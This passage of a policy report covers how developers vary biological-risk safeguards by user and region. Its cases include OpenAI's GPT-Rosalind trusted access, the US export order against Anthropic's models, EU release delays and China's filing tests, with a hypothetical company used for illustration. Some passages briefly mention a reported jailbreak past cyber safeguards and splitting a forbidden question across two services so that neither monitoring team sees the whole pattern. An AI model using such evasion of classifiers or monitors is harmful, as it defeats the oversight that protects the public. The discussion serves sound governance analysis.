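The authority needs **regulatory capacity**, meaning the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The Commission formally meets this condition, but its capacity is largely untested. Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and judging a biological classifier also requires specialists.

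For EU rules to determine a developer's worldwide configuration, the EU has to demand more than other governments do. It does for risk assessment and outside testing, but the Code does not set a refusal rate or a classifier threshold, so a developer can adopt the European process worldwide without changing what its model refuses. The most drastic restriction on access in 2026 came from the US government, whose June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for everyone.

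The effect is stronger when the regulated activity is inelastic, meaning it can't move away to escape the rules. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer can't escape it by moving its headquarters. Attackers, however, can switch to another region's version in minutes, which gives the AI Office a reason to care about the settings used outside Europe.

Companies apply one standard everywhere when their product is non-divisible, meaning that splitting it by region is illegal, impractical or too expensive. Classifiers and account checks run outside the model, so regional versions are technically possible. Testing costs and the difficulty of keeping users on their own region's version push developers towards a single worldwide configuration.

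The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strong for testing and documentation, since a developer can use its European test results everywhere. It is weaker for classifier settings. If developers keep those the same worldwide, the more likely reason is that biological risk is hard to confine to one market.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models for life sciences research are the most fully documented example of safeguards that vary by user. OpenAI initially limited the first model to approved enterprise customers in the United States, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (April 2026). Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

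The vetting serves much of the purpose that a classifier otherwise would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained that version not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and made trusted access its primary safeguard. The model still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI blocks answers in real time on its widely available models, but for this one it monitors use instead and can narrow or revoke a customer's access.

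This arrangement suits a laboratory whose ordinary work would constantly trigger a classifier, but a malicious employee may get an answer before anyone reviews the account. To reduce that risk, OpenAI requires customers to limit access to people who need it and to have controls against insider threats.

GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, shows how much the configuration alone can change. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, with no extra biology training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the models refused these shares of the questions:

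| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 1.8% |

When refusals did not count as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, against 63.3% for Astra. Both have the same weights, so the gap reflects the different limits on what each will answer. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, because safety training may hide ability. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% on it, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

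OpenAI also varies safeguards among its approved customers. Its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier for frontier biology. Discovery customers use the 5.5 model with safeguards specific to that tier and stricter monitoring, and they need a further review to move to the Research tier.

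Some of the rules also close gaps in regional separation. Customers may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work, so they can't build it into a product and resell it across a border. OpenAI does not offer it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. Approval for one university laboratory does not cover everyone with an email address at that university.

### Other developers, and where geography still matters

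Anthropic similarly lets anyone use Fable 5.1 but limits Mythos 5.1 to trusted access, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Google DeepMind is looking to provide trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models as part of its work with a new British biosecurity laboratory.

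Meta has come closest to describing a regional safeguard. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of safety frameworks, Meta's framework includes sanctions screening and "geo-gating", which means blocking access from particular places, among its example mitigations. Like a list of supported countries, geo-gating determines who can use the model at all, but it does not give two countries different biological safeguards.

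No developer states in these documents that its biological safeguards differ by jurisdiction. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions no regional settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards built to deliver the models safely "around the world" and adapted to each model's capabilities. A developer could still vary a classifier threshold by country without announcing it, so the public documents cannot show what developers do in practice.

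Geography affects who can get the less restricted versions. For almost five months, GPT-Rosalind was open only to American organisations. The Rosalind Academic Plan, which OpenAI announced in October in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, offers sponsored access only to laboratories at US universities. A virologist at a Polish university has to apply through an enterprise or business agreement, and without approval she can use only the general model, which has a higher refusal rate. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic says it is working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for life scientists.

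Part of the reason may be that developers find it easier to vet researchers in their own country. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that it is harder to define "legitimate" researchers outside US institutions. She considers this unfair to international scientists. The difficulty also weakens the vetted option in Larkfield's comparison, which depends on approving the laboratories that send most of the research queries, wherever they are. Larkfield could make vetting easier by working with national biosafety authorities and research funders that already know the laboratories in their countries.

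Outsiders can check for undisclosed regional differences by sending the same harmless but borderline biology questions from several countries and comparing the refusal rates. They would need about 550 questions per country to have a good chance of telling an 8% refusal rate from a 4% one. They should also use the same type of account everywhere, since a difference between a free account in Paris and a vetted one in Boston could come from the account type rather than the regional settings.

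## Delaying a model or withholding it from a market

A developer that can't settle on safeguards for a market in time can keep the model out of that market. For Larkfield, leaving China aside, this is a realistic choice mainly in the EU. A company can hardly sell across the United States while excluding one state.

Developers most often hold back a model because paperwork is unfinished, such as a missing model report in the EU. Such a delay usually lasts weeks and is a poor indicator of how dangerous the model is.

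A developer may also judge that the remaining biological risk is unacceptable. Biological harm crosses borders, so this is seldom a reason to withhold the model from only one market. If the developer's published framework promises no release while the risk is unacceptable, releasing the model only in America would break that promise. A regional hold makes more sense when regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or when the AI Office has asked for a test that is still running.

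Sometimes the law is unclear, and Larkfield may not know how good a biological classifier must be to satisfy the AI Office. A market may also not be worth the cost of complying, which is more often true for small companies than for large ones.

### Delay, partial release, withdrawal and restricted access

A developer that delays a model does the same compliance work later. In a partial release, it typically offers the model through its programming interface (API) but not in its own app. This removes little of the compliance work under the AI Act, because recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market. Larkfield would owe the AI Office the same biological assessment for an API-only release as for a full one. An API-only release might spare it some data protection duties, since a business that builds on the API is often responsible for its own users' personal data.

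Withdrawing a model that people already use can break customers' software overnight. If a developer restricts access everywhere, as with trusted access for biology, but all the approved organisations are in one country, the model is in effect withheld from other markets. Approving even one European company could bring the model under the AI Act, which counts the first commercial supply in the EU as placing on the market, even if the customer doesn't pay.

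### The study of 375 releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares when 375 language models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the United States, the EU and the UK. The companies released the models between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, they delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

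The researchers count 68 cases in all. That is close to the sum of 11% and 7% of 375 (about 41 and 26), so they probably count a model twice if it was late in both places.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively name regulation as the primary cause of 56 cases, though not necessarily the only one. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three cases fall into neither group.

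If the researchers were wrong about a quarter of the 56 cases they attributed mainly to regulation, it would still be the main cause of 42 of the 68. A systematic error would be more serious. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation in public, and little reason to admit that its engineers were late or that it expected few customers. Public sources can also miss a safety concern that the company never disclosed. GovAI's technical reports get extensive feedback but do not go through formal peer review.

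Comparing each market with the United States also misses any delay that all countries share. Under its calendar, Larkfield holds back the launch everywhere until the model report is ready for the AI Office. The study would record no delay for such a model, even though EU law helped set the launch date.

Data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier to release. Companies seem to have held back models that handle images, audio or live video more often than text models. Help with a biological weapon would mostly be text, so the models held back most often probably did not pose the greatest biological risk.

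The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws. The researchers attribute the difference between the two markets to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. If they are right, companies respond to how clearly an authority explains a rule as well as to what the rule demands. The AI Office could then prevent some delays by explaining early what evidence it expects for a biological classifier, without accepting a weaker classifier.

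*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. The finding therefore can't show how companies behave when they face fines or a recall. The paper warns that enforcement could create barriers later.

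In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. This is mildly reassuring because the AI Act's duties already applied. However, delays had generally been falling over the period, and other explanations in the study include more mature compliance departments and clearer data protection rules.

### Meta's Llama and the Claude app

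In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its dispute was over data protection, not the AI Act. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.2 that September, but the licence for the multimodal versions excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. The exclusion did not apply to the text-only versions, or to people using products that others had built on the multimodal ones.

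A licence like this can keep a European bank from building on a model. Meta did not present it as a biological safeguard, and it would be almost useless as one, because someone planning an attack would ignore the licence and download the weights.

The Claude 3 Opus case was a partial release. Anthropic made the model available to European developers through the API at launch on 4 March 2024, but didn't open its own app to EU users until 14 May, 71 days later. During that time, Claude 3 Opus ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

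The 71-day delay in Europe applied to the app but not the API. European start-ups could build on the model from the first day, and anyone in Europe with an API account and harmful intentions could also use it. A developer that wanted to withhold a model because of biological risk would have to block access through the API as well as the app.

### The American order of June 2026

In the most drastic case, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, days after launching Fable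 5.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Commerce Department's action the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The department was concerned about hacking rather than biology. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities. The department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Its claim that giving someone access to a model counts as an export was also new.

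LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic objected that it had seen only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company did not think this justified recalling a product given to hundreds of millions of people. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied that some things mattered more than revenue cycles and a company's valuation before it went public. Two days before the order, Anthropic had itself called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

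The same dispute could easily arise over a biological classifier. Any classifier will probably miss some phrasings of a harmful request, so a government that recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak would leave few capable models on sale. But even a narrow jailbreak could give an attacker the one answer they lack. A developer can prepare for this argument by recording how each known jailbreak works, which biological questions it gets the model to answer, and how quickly staff can block it.

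In a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply that model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, though the government later eased the restrictions further.

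Larkfield Ireland answers to the AI Office for the model, but under an order like the first one, its Irish directors and European biologists would lose access to the model the same day. They could not check a test result or investigate an incident. Outside evaluators who were not American would also have to stop work.

Customers also need a plan for a sudden withdrawal. National Law Review advises them to find every internal tool that calls the affected model, including calls through aliases or automatic fallbacks. A hospital whose software always switches to the newest model could lose a service without knowing that the service depended on that model.

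CSIS sees the order as a sign that the administration's preference for deregulation has limits. Only ten days earlier, the White House had created a voluntary system for companies to show models to the government before release. The GovAI researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

### European access to Mythos

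European authorities had been trying to get access to Mythos since the spring. Anthropic had previewed the model in April and limited it to vetted institutions, which used it to find and repair security flaws. In early May, the company declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission its own new cyber model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

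The law may not have supported him. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and a model open only to American organisations may not be on it. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. If Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, the AI Office can probably request access to that underlying model, perhaps with its safeguards reduced. If a developer withholds only the less restricted version from Europe, the AI Office may therefore still be able to examine the model's biological capabilities.

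Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but they negotiated its type and scope for months, and the American order complicated the talks. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It did not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA gained access after the AI Office's powers took effect, but Anthropic had made the offer before then, so it is hard to say how much the powers contributed. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, so its access does not give the EU a biological test of the model.

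In the same month, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested the original Mythos and Mythos 5. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that outside testers can still find problems after release, but by then the developer can no longer change the safeguards before launch.

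### Late and missing releases since August 2026

In October 2026, Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, were on sale in the United States but largely unavailable in the EU. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) links their absence to the combined effect of the EU's rules on data protection, interoperability and AI. All three are consumer products, so their absence doesn't show that the AI Act's duties on biological risk delayed any underlying model.

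Apple said in June that it would leave the new Siri out of its autumn software in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. The dispute is over how much access to its phones' functions Apple must give rival assistants.

The restriction on Mythos 5.1 is the closest example of a geographic limit with biological misuse as a stated reason. Ticong reports that only selected American organisations can use it, because it can do sensitive cybersecurity and biology research that others could misuse. This is Anthropic's own access policy, and the company says it is working to widen access. European scientists can still use Fable 5.1. None of these companies has blamed a biological safeguard rule for keeping a model out of Europe.

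Such cases may stay rare because a developer worried only about biology can block biology questions and release everything else, roughly as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that has broken data protection law in training can't fix the problem as easily, because the personal data has already shaped the weights.

### What withholding saves and what it signals

Suppose, using invented figures, that the new model would earn Larkfield $60 million a year in the EU after running costs, and that the tests and documents required only by EU law would cost $5 million a year. Staying out permanently would save $5 million a year but lose $60 million, so compliance costs alone can't justify staying out. A start-up that expected to earn $2 million a year in the EU and faced the same compliance costs would reasonably stay out.

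A two-month delay would cost Larkfield about $10 million. The largest possible fine would be $60 million, or 3% of the group's $2 billion turnover. If Larkfield used the two months to repair a weak biological assessment, the delay would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the full fine by more than about 17 percentage points. The possibility of a recall strengthens the case for delay, since a recall would also upset customers who had already built on the model.

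Regulators will draw conclusions from a delayed or withheld release. If Larkfield tells the AI Office at the start that an outside evaluator needs three more weeks, the delay shows that its process can stop a release. If Larkfield stops replying after a hard question about its classifier and launches only in America, the AI Office may suspect that the answer was unfavorable. Officials in California could ask the same question, because Larkfield's framework there covers the same model.

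Larkfield should record why it is holding the model back, who decided, and what would have to change before release. It should give the same reason in every country. A company that tells officials in Brussels the law is uncertain, but tells its investors it is short of computing power, will find it hard to defend either statement later.

### Withholding as a threat

A company can also keep a product out of a market to put pressure on the regulator. Smartmania's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho* reports that Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple, says the company is using Siri's absence to turn frustrated customers against the EU's approach. Apple says the Commission's demands could endanger privacy and security, and that the Commission rejected its proposed compromise. The Commission answers that no EU law forbids the launch and that the choice is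 Apple's.

24tv.ua's *Siri на базі ШІ затримується в ЄС* notes that Apple has not confirmed any such strategy. Apple's earlier AI features reached the EU about five months late, in March 2025, and Gurman treats a similar wait as the best case for Siri. An outsider can't easily tell a bargaining tactic from a real engineering dispute, since both delay the product for months.

Some people can be receptive to this kind of pressure. Rich Pleeth, the head of a logistics company, argued in Fortune (2025) that Britain's risk-averse approach to AI would have frustrated Alan Turing. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, is more measured in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. He wants policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor when they design and apply AI rules.

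The threat to withhold a model looks weaker for biological safeguards than it does for Siri. Larkfield would give up $60 million a year to avoid $5 million of work, and the AI Office could see that Larkfield was unlikely to hold out for long. OpenAI's approach to the Commission in May also showed how quickly a rival can offer itself as an alternative. The threat would be more serious if several leading developers stayed out together, or if the AI Office demanded a change that made the model much worse for ordinary users.

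The Commission can consider how delaying or withholding a model would harm European scientists and still refuse to negotiate the level of protection. It can clarify a requirement that a developer finds vague, but a developer who finds the requirement too strict should have to show why the risk would be acceptable with a weaker classifier.

### Biological risk when the model stays on sale elsewhere

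Withholding a model from one region does little to stop a biological attack. In the invented comparison of safeguard configurations, a strict classifier used worldwide missed 50 of 1,000 harmful requests. If Larkfield kept the model out of Europe and the 300 harmful requests from there disappeared, the classifier would miss 35. But if 80% of those European requests still reached the model through VPNs, the classifier would miss 47.

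If Larkfield had withheld the model from Europe, it would have prevented three harmful answers, but European biologists would have been unable to use the model for 3 million legitimate queries a year. The strict classifier would have wrongly blocked only 240,000 of those queries. Withholding the model could even be worse than launching it in Europe if the version sold elsewhere has a weaker classifier, because some attackers would switch to that version.

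A regional hold can also reduce a model's testing. A developer that launches only in America may be able to skip the Code's outside biological evaluation and send the AI Office no model report. The AI Office would then know less about a model that could still contribute to an epidemic in Europe. Larkfield can keep the outside evaluation by promising it in the common text of its framework.

Restricting a model everywhere is more effective than withholding it from one market, because a VPN doesn't help someone who needs an approved account. But the benefit depends on which other models an attacker can get. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese developers are catching up and openly releasing models with weaker safeguards. It cites a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that DeepSeek's R1 was highly susceptible to jailbreaking. If an open model is nearly as good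 at biology as Larkfield's, withholding Larkfield's protects very few people. If Larkfield's is far ahead, limiting it to vetted laboratories could prevent real harm until open models catch up, and defenders could use that time to improve DNA screening and vaccines.

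## Building a separate model stack for China

Larkfield can serve the EU, California and New York with one set of weights by changing its documents and, if necessary, a classifier threshold. Serving mainland China is harder because a provider must test a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden content, much of it political, and file with the regulator before releasing it to the public. The model would have to refuse questions there that it answers in the EU.

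The leading US developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not offer their general models to the public in mainland China. Foreign phone and car makers, which already have millions of customers there, mostly use models that Chinese companies have filed with regulators. Larkfield could train a second model or use a partner's. Either way, it would have a separate stack, with its own weights, filters, servers, logs and responsible company.

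### The filing procedure

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the mainland public, including services offered through an API. They do not cover a company that builds or uses a model without offering it to that public. Larkfield's Shanghai office could therefore use the main model for its own research without filing. A chat application for Shanghai residents would have to go through the whole procedure if it could shape public opinion, and a general chatbot almost certainly could.

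1. The provider documents its training data, builds banks of test questions and a keyword list, and tests the model against the national standard.
2. It submits its assessment with the filing, normally to the cyberspace office of its province or city.
3. Officials can ask it to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and to give them technical help.
4. The authorities publish the names of the services that have completed filing.
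5. After an important update, the provider repeats its own safety assessment and amends the filing if necessary.

Few American laboratories would want to explain to a Chinese authority how they built their most valuable product. Larkfield would have to go through the procedure even if it kept its servers in Virginia. Under Article 20, the Cyberspace Administration has other agencies take "technical measures" against services from abroad that break Chinese rules, which in practice usually means blocking them.

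Chinese authorities targeted unfiled models in the first phase of a national campaign in 2025, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. By June, platforms in Shanghai had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline, though for several kinds of violation.

China's revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 with a new article that supports AI development but also stresses ethics and risk assessment. During the year, the regulator also published filings for AI services that run on phones, listing seven in July and three more in September, as etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026) reported.

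### What the national standard measures

The tests come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The regulator classes the standard as "recommended", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it in May 2026, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are. But the standard exists partly to support filing, so applicants will probably have to pass the tests.

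It lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism, nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The other two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

| What the provider tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
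|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No bank | 4,000 items by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand; 98% by software |
| Generated content | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 by hand; 1,000 by software | 90% of answers clean |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

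The banks have to cover every language the service supports, and the provider updates them at least monthly. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. Before collecting data from any source, it checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as output that comes directly from the model, before any other processing. On a literal reading, if Larkfield put a political classifier around its main model for Chinese users, the classifier would not count towards this score. If the model failed, Larkfield would have to train its weights further, which would produce a second model. In Europe it can usually satisfy a stricter regulator by adjusting software outside the model, so this definition is a large part of why one global model rarely serves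 China.

A model also fails the test if it refuses too many questions. It has to answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. The questions it must answer cover China's political system, culture and history, as well as health. A provider that blocked almost all biology queries, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, might come close to the limit. If a bank of 500 questions included the minimum of 20 on health and the model refused all 20, its refusal rate would already be 4%.

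### Biology in the filing tests

None of the 31 risk types mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. An examiner could probably fit most requests for help with such weapons under the promotion of terrorism, harm to national security, danger to another person's health, or the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But the provider writes the question banks and can meet every minimum without including a question about biology. The minimums for the individual risks add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions on generated content, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870 within those risks.

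Even a provider that did include biology could pass with a model that answers questions about biological weapons. If 20 of the 500 questions in its refusal bank were about these weapons, a model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would score 96%, above the pass mark. Averaging over many subjects is a reasonable way to check for insults and rumours, because one more or less matters little, but it is a poor way to check for weapons help, because a single answer could matter a great deal.

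Like xAI's 2025 release criterion, the Chinese tests measure refusals, not uplift. Larkfield could therefore reuse almost none of its biological results for the AI Office in a Chinese filing, and almost nothing from that filing in its EU model report.

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) to support the Interim Measures. The document told providers to focus on the risk that AI might "create biological or chemical weapons", but set no test for that risk. It also required companies building on a third party's foundation model to use one already on file. The 2025 standard contains neither provision, although the Measures still require foundation models to come from lawful sources.

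### CBRN in the Safety Governance Framework

China's policy documents address CBRN misuse more directly than its filing tests do. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) reports that under the first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles "must not be used" in training. Excluding such data has an advantage over a classifier because the knowledge stays out of the weights even after a developer publishes them.

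Version 2.0, from September 2025, describes the problem in more detail. China Daily quotes a passage on losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to the passage, broad training data may include the foundations of this knowledge, and some systems can also retrieve information from outside sources, so extremists or terrorists could learn to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons. This is much closer to the Western laws' concern with assistance to attackers than anything in the filing standard.

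The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the framework to China's most influential AI standards body. It describes a significant evolution in the risks covered and a new rubric for grading them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration published the text in Chinese and English, with a statement presenting it as a contribution to consensus and international cooperation.

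The framework is guidance, so no company can lose a filing for ignoring its passage on biological weapons. The Interim Measures are binding, and the 2025 standard is nearly binding for anyone who needs to file. A Chinese provider therefore has a strong legal incentive to train its model to avoid separatism and a much weaker one to train it to avoid pathogen enhancement. Incident reporting follows a similar pattern. According to Mondaq's summary, TC260's 2025 guide on emergencies lists serious breaches of socialist core values and large data leaks as its examples of events that providers may have to report immediately.

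Biological misuse is still illegal in China even though the standard omits it. Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. The standard also directs providers to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. These duties could stop a would-be attacker if the company's keywords and classifiers detect dangerous biology.

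### Apple, Samsung and their Chinese partners

Apple, for example, went through the procedure using a Shanghai subsidiary, Apple Technology Development. The subsidiary completed a filing for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, on 8 July 2026. The filing did not put the features on sale, and 聯合新聞網's *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？* noted at the time that they still needed safety assessment and technical adaptation.

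On 29 September, several iPhone models received new network permits. etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that these permits list three filed models: Apple's own, Alibaba's general model Qwen, and Alibaba's image generator Tongyi Wanxiang. Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* treats this as a separate approval, granted by the industry ministry. On 9 November, Shanghai's cyberspace regulator said that Apple had also registered Apple Intelligence for tablets and laptops, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

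The features were still in testing on 30 November. Apple released a third test version of iOS 27.3 that day and planned the public release for December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Apple, iOS 27.3 beta 3'ü yayınladı*. That public release leaves out the more advanced Siri Apple announced in June.

Apple Intelligence in China will use models from both Apple and Alibaba. *Apple встроит китайскую модель Qwen в Siri и другие функции Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Apple's models handle translation, summaries and photo editing, while Alibaba's Qwen answers questions about documents and writes new text. Siri can pass general-knowledge questions to Qwen if the user gives permission, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). Someone in Shanghai who asks an iPhone about a virus will probably get an answer from Qwen, with whatever biological safeguards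 Alibaba has chosen.

Apple's own model for China also has different weights from the models it uses elsewhere, though few customers will notice because the brand is the same. Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained the model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. For its other markets, Apple rebuilt its AI on Google's Gemini models, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*.

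To get approval, Apple and Alibaba also agreed to let the Chinese authorities check model updates. If officials check each update before release, an urgent fix to a biological safeguard might have to wait for that check.

Samsung's Galaxy AI completed filing in the same July batch as Apple's service and those of Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Nubia, according to 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*. Samsung had announced in January 2024 that it would use Baidu's Ernie model for some features of Galaxy S24 phones in China. Car makers have made similar deals. BMW said in 2025 that cars it builds in China would have an assistant based on Qwen.

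For models that run on the device, the standard requires a local security module that reviews outputs with keywords and keeps logs. The module must update its keyword list whenever the device is online. An offline device still filters outputs, but its keyword list could be weeks out of date, and nobody at the company can monitor the conversation as it happens.

### The stack, layer by layer

Larkfield can enter China with its own model or with a partner's. The choice determines who controls each biological safeguard.

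| Layer | EU and US service | Own model for China | Partner's filed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Main model | Main model with further training, or a new model | Partner's |
| Filters | Larkfield's biological classifiers | The same classifiers, plus keyword and content filters for Chinese rules | Partner's, plus any that Larkfield adds in its own app |
| Hosting | Larkfield's servers or an American cloud | Usually servers in mainland China | Partner's cloud |
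| Logs | Larkfield's monitoring team | A local team that also reports illegal use to the authorities | Partner, with whatever access the contract gives Larkfield |
| Legal entity | Larkfield Inc. and Larkfield Ireland | A Chinese subsidiary | The partner, and usually a subsidiary that files Larkfield's own service |

Larkfield could carry its biological safeguards over to a separate Chinese model almost unchanged, and it would probably have to. If it makes the Chinese version by training the main model further, that version remains a frontier model under California law, and Larkfield's published framework would apply to users in Shanghai unless the framework excluded them.

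Security is the obstacle, because Larkfield would have to put a version of its most valuable weights on servers in China, where it would be hard to prevent theft or refuse a government demand. The US government might also object, since the Commerce Department argued in June 2026 that giving foreigners access to a model counts as an export. A smaller model that Larkfield trained separately would reduce both problems but require another round of biological tests.

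Using a partner's model would avoid these difficulties, but Larkfield would lose control of the refusal training and probably the monitoring. Its safety framework covers models that Larkfield trained, so it would not cover the partner's. Larkfield could put its own biological classifier in front of the partner's model, because a classifier needs only the request as input. It could also make the contract conditional on the partner's biological test results. The filing rules don't require either measure.

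Separate logs weaken monitoring even when both services have good classifiers. If a user splits a forbidden question into twenty innocuous ones and sends ten to each service, each monitoring team will see only half the pattern. Chinese data and privacy law and European privacy law both make it hard to combine the records.

### Chinese developers serving the EU and the United States

Alibaba and DeepSeek have the opposite problem. They built their models for Chinese rules and offer them to people in Europe and America through hosted services and as weights that anyone can download.

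Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so it affects users wherever the model is deployed. Under the filing standard, the model's direct output is tested, which gives Chinese developers good reason to train political refusals into the weights, and foreign users sometimes encounter them. Developers may also train in biological refusals, but the filing rules give them little reason to do so thoroughly.

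Classifiers apply abroad only if the developer also runs them on its foreign service. When an American cloud company hosts downloaded DeepSeek weights, its customers get the cloud company's filters and monitoring, if it has any, and none of DeepSeek's. Account checks may also be weaker abroad, because Chinese online services generally have to verify a user's identity, usually through a registered phone number, whereas a foreign user may need only an email address.

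Western law fills the gap for some models and not others, because its heaviest duties depend largely on training compute. According to DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024, its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the product of these two numbers, which is 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American states' threshold. DeepSeek would have no duty in the EU to assess the model's biological risk unless the Commission designated it, and California would not require a safety framework for it.

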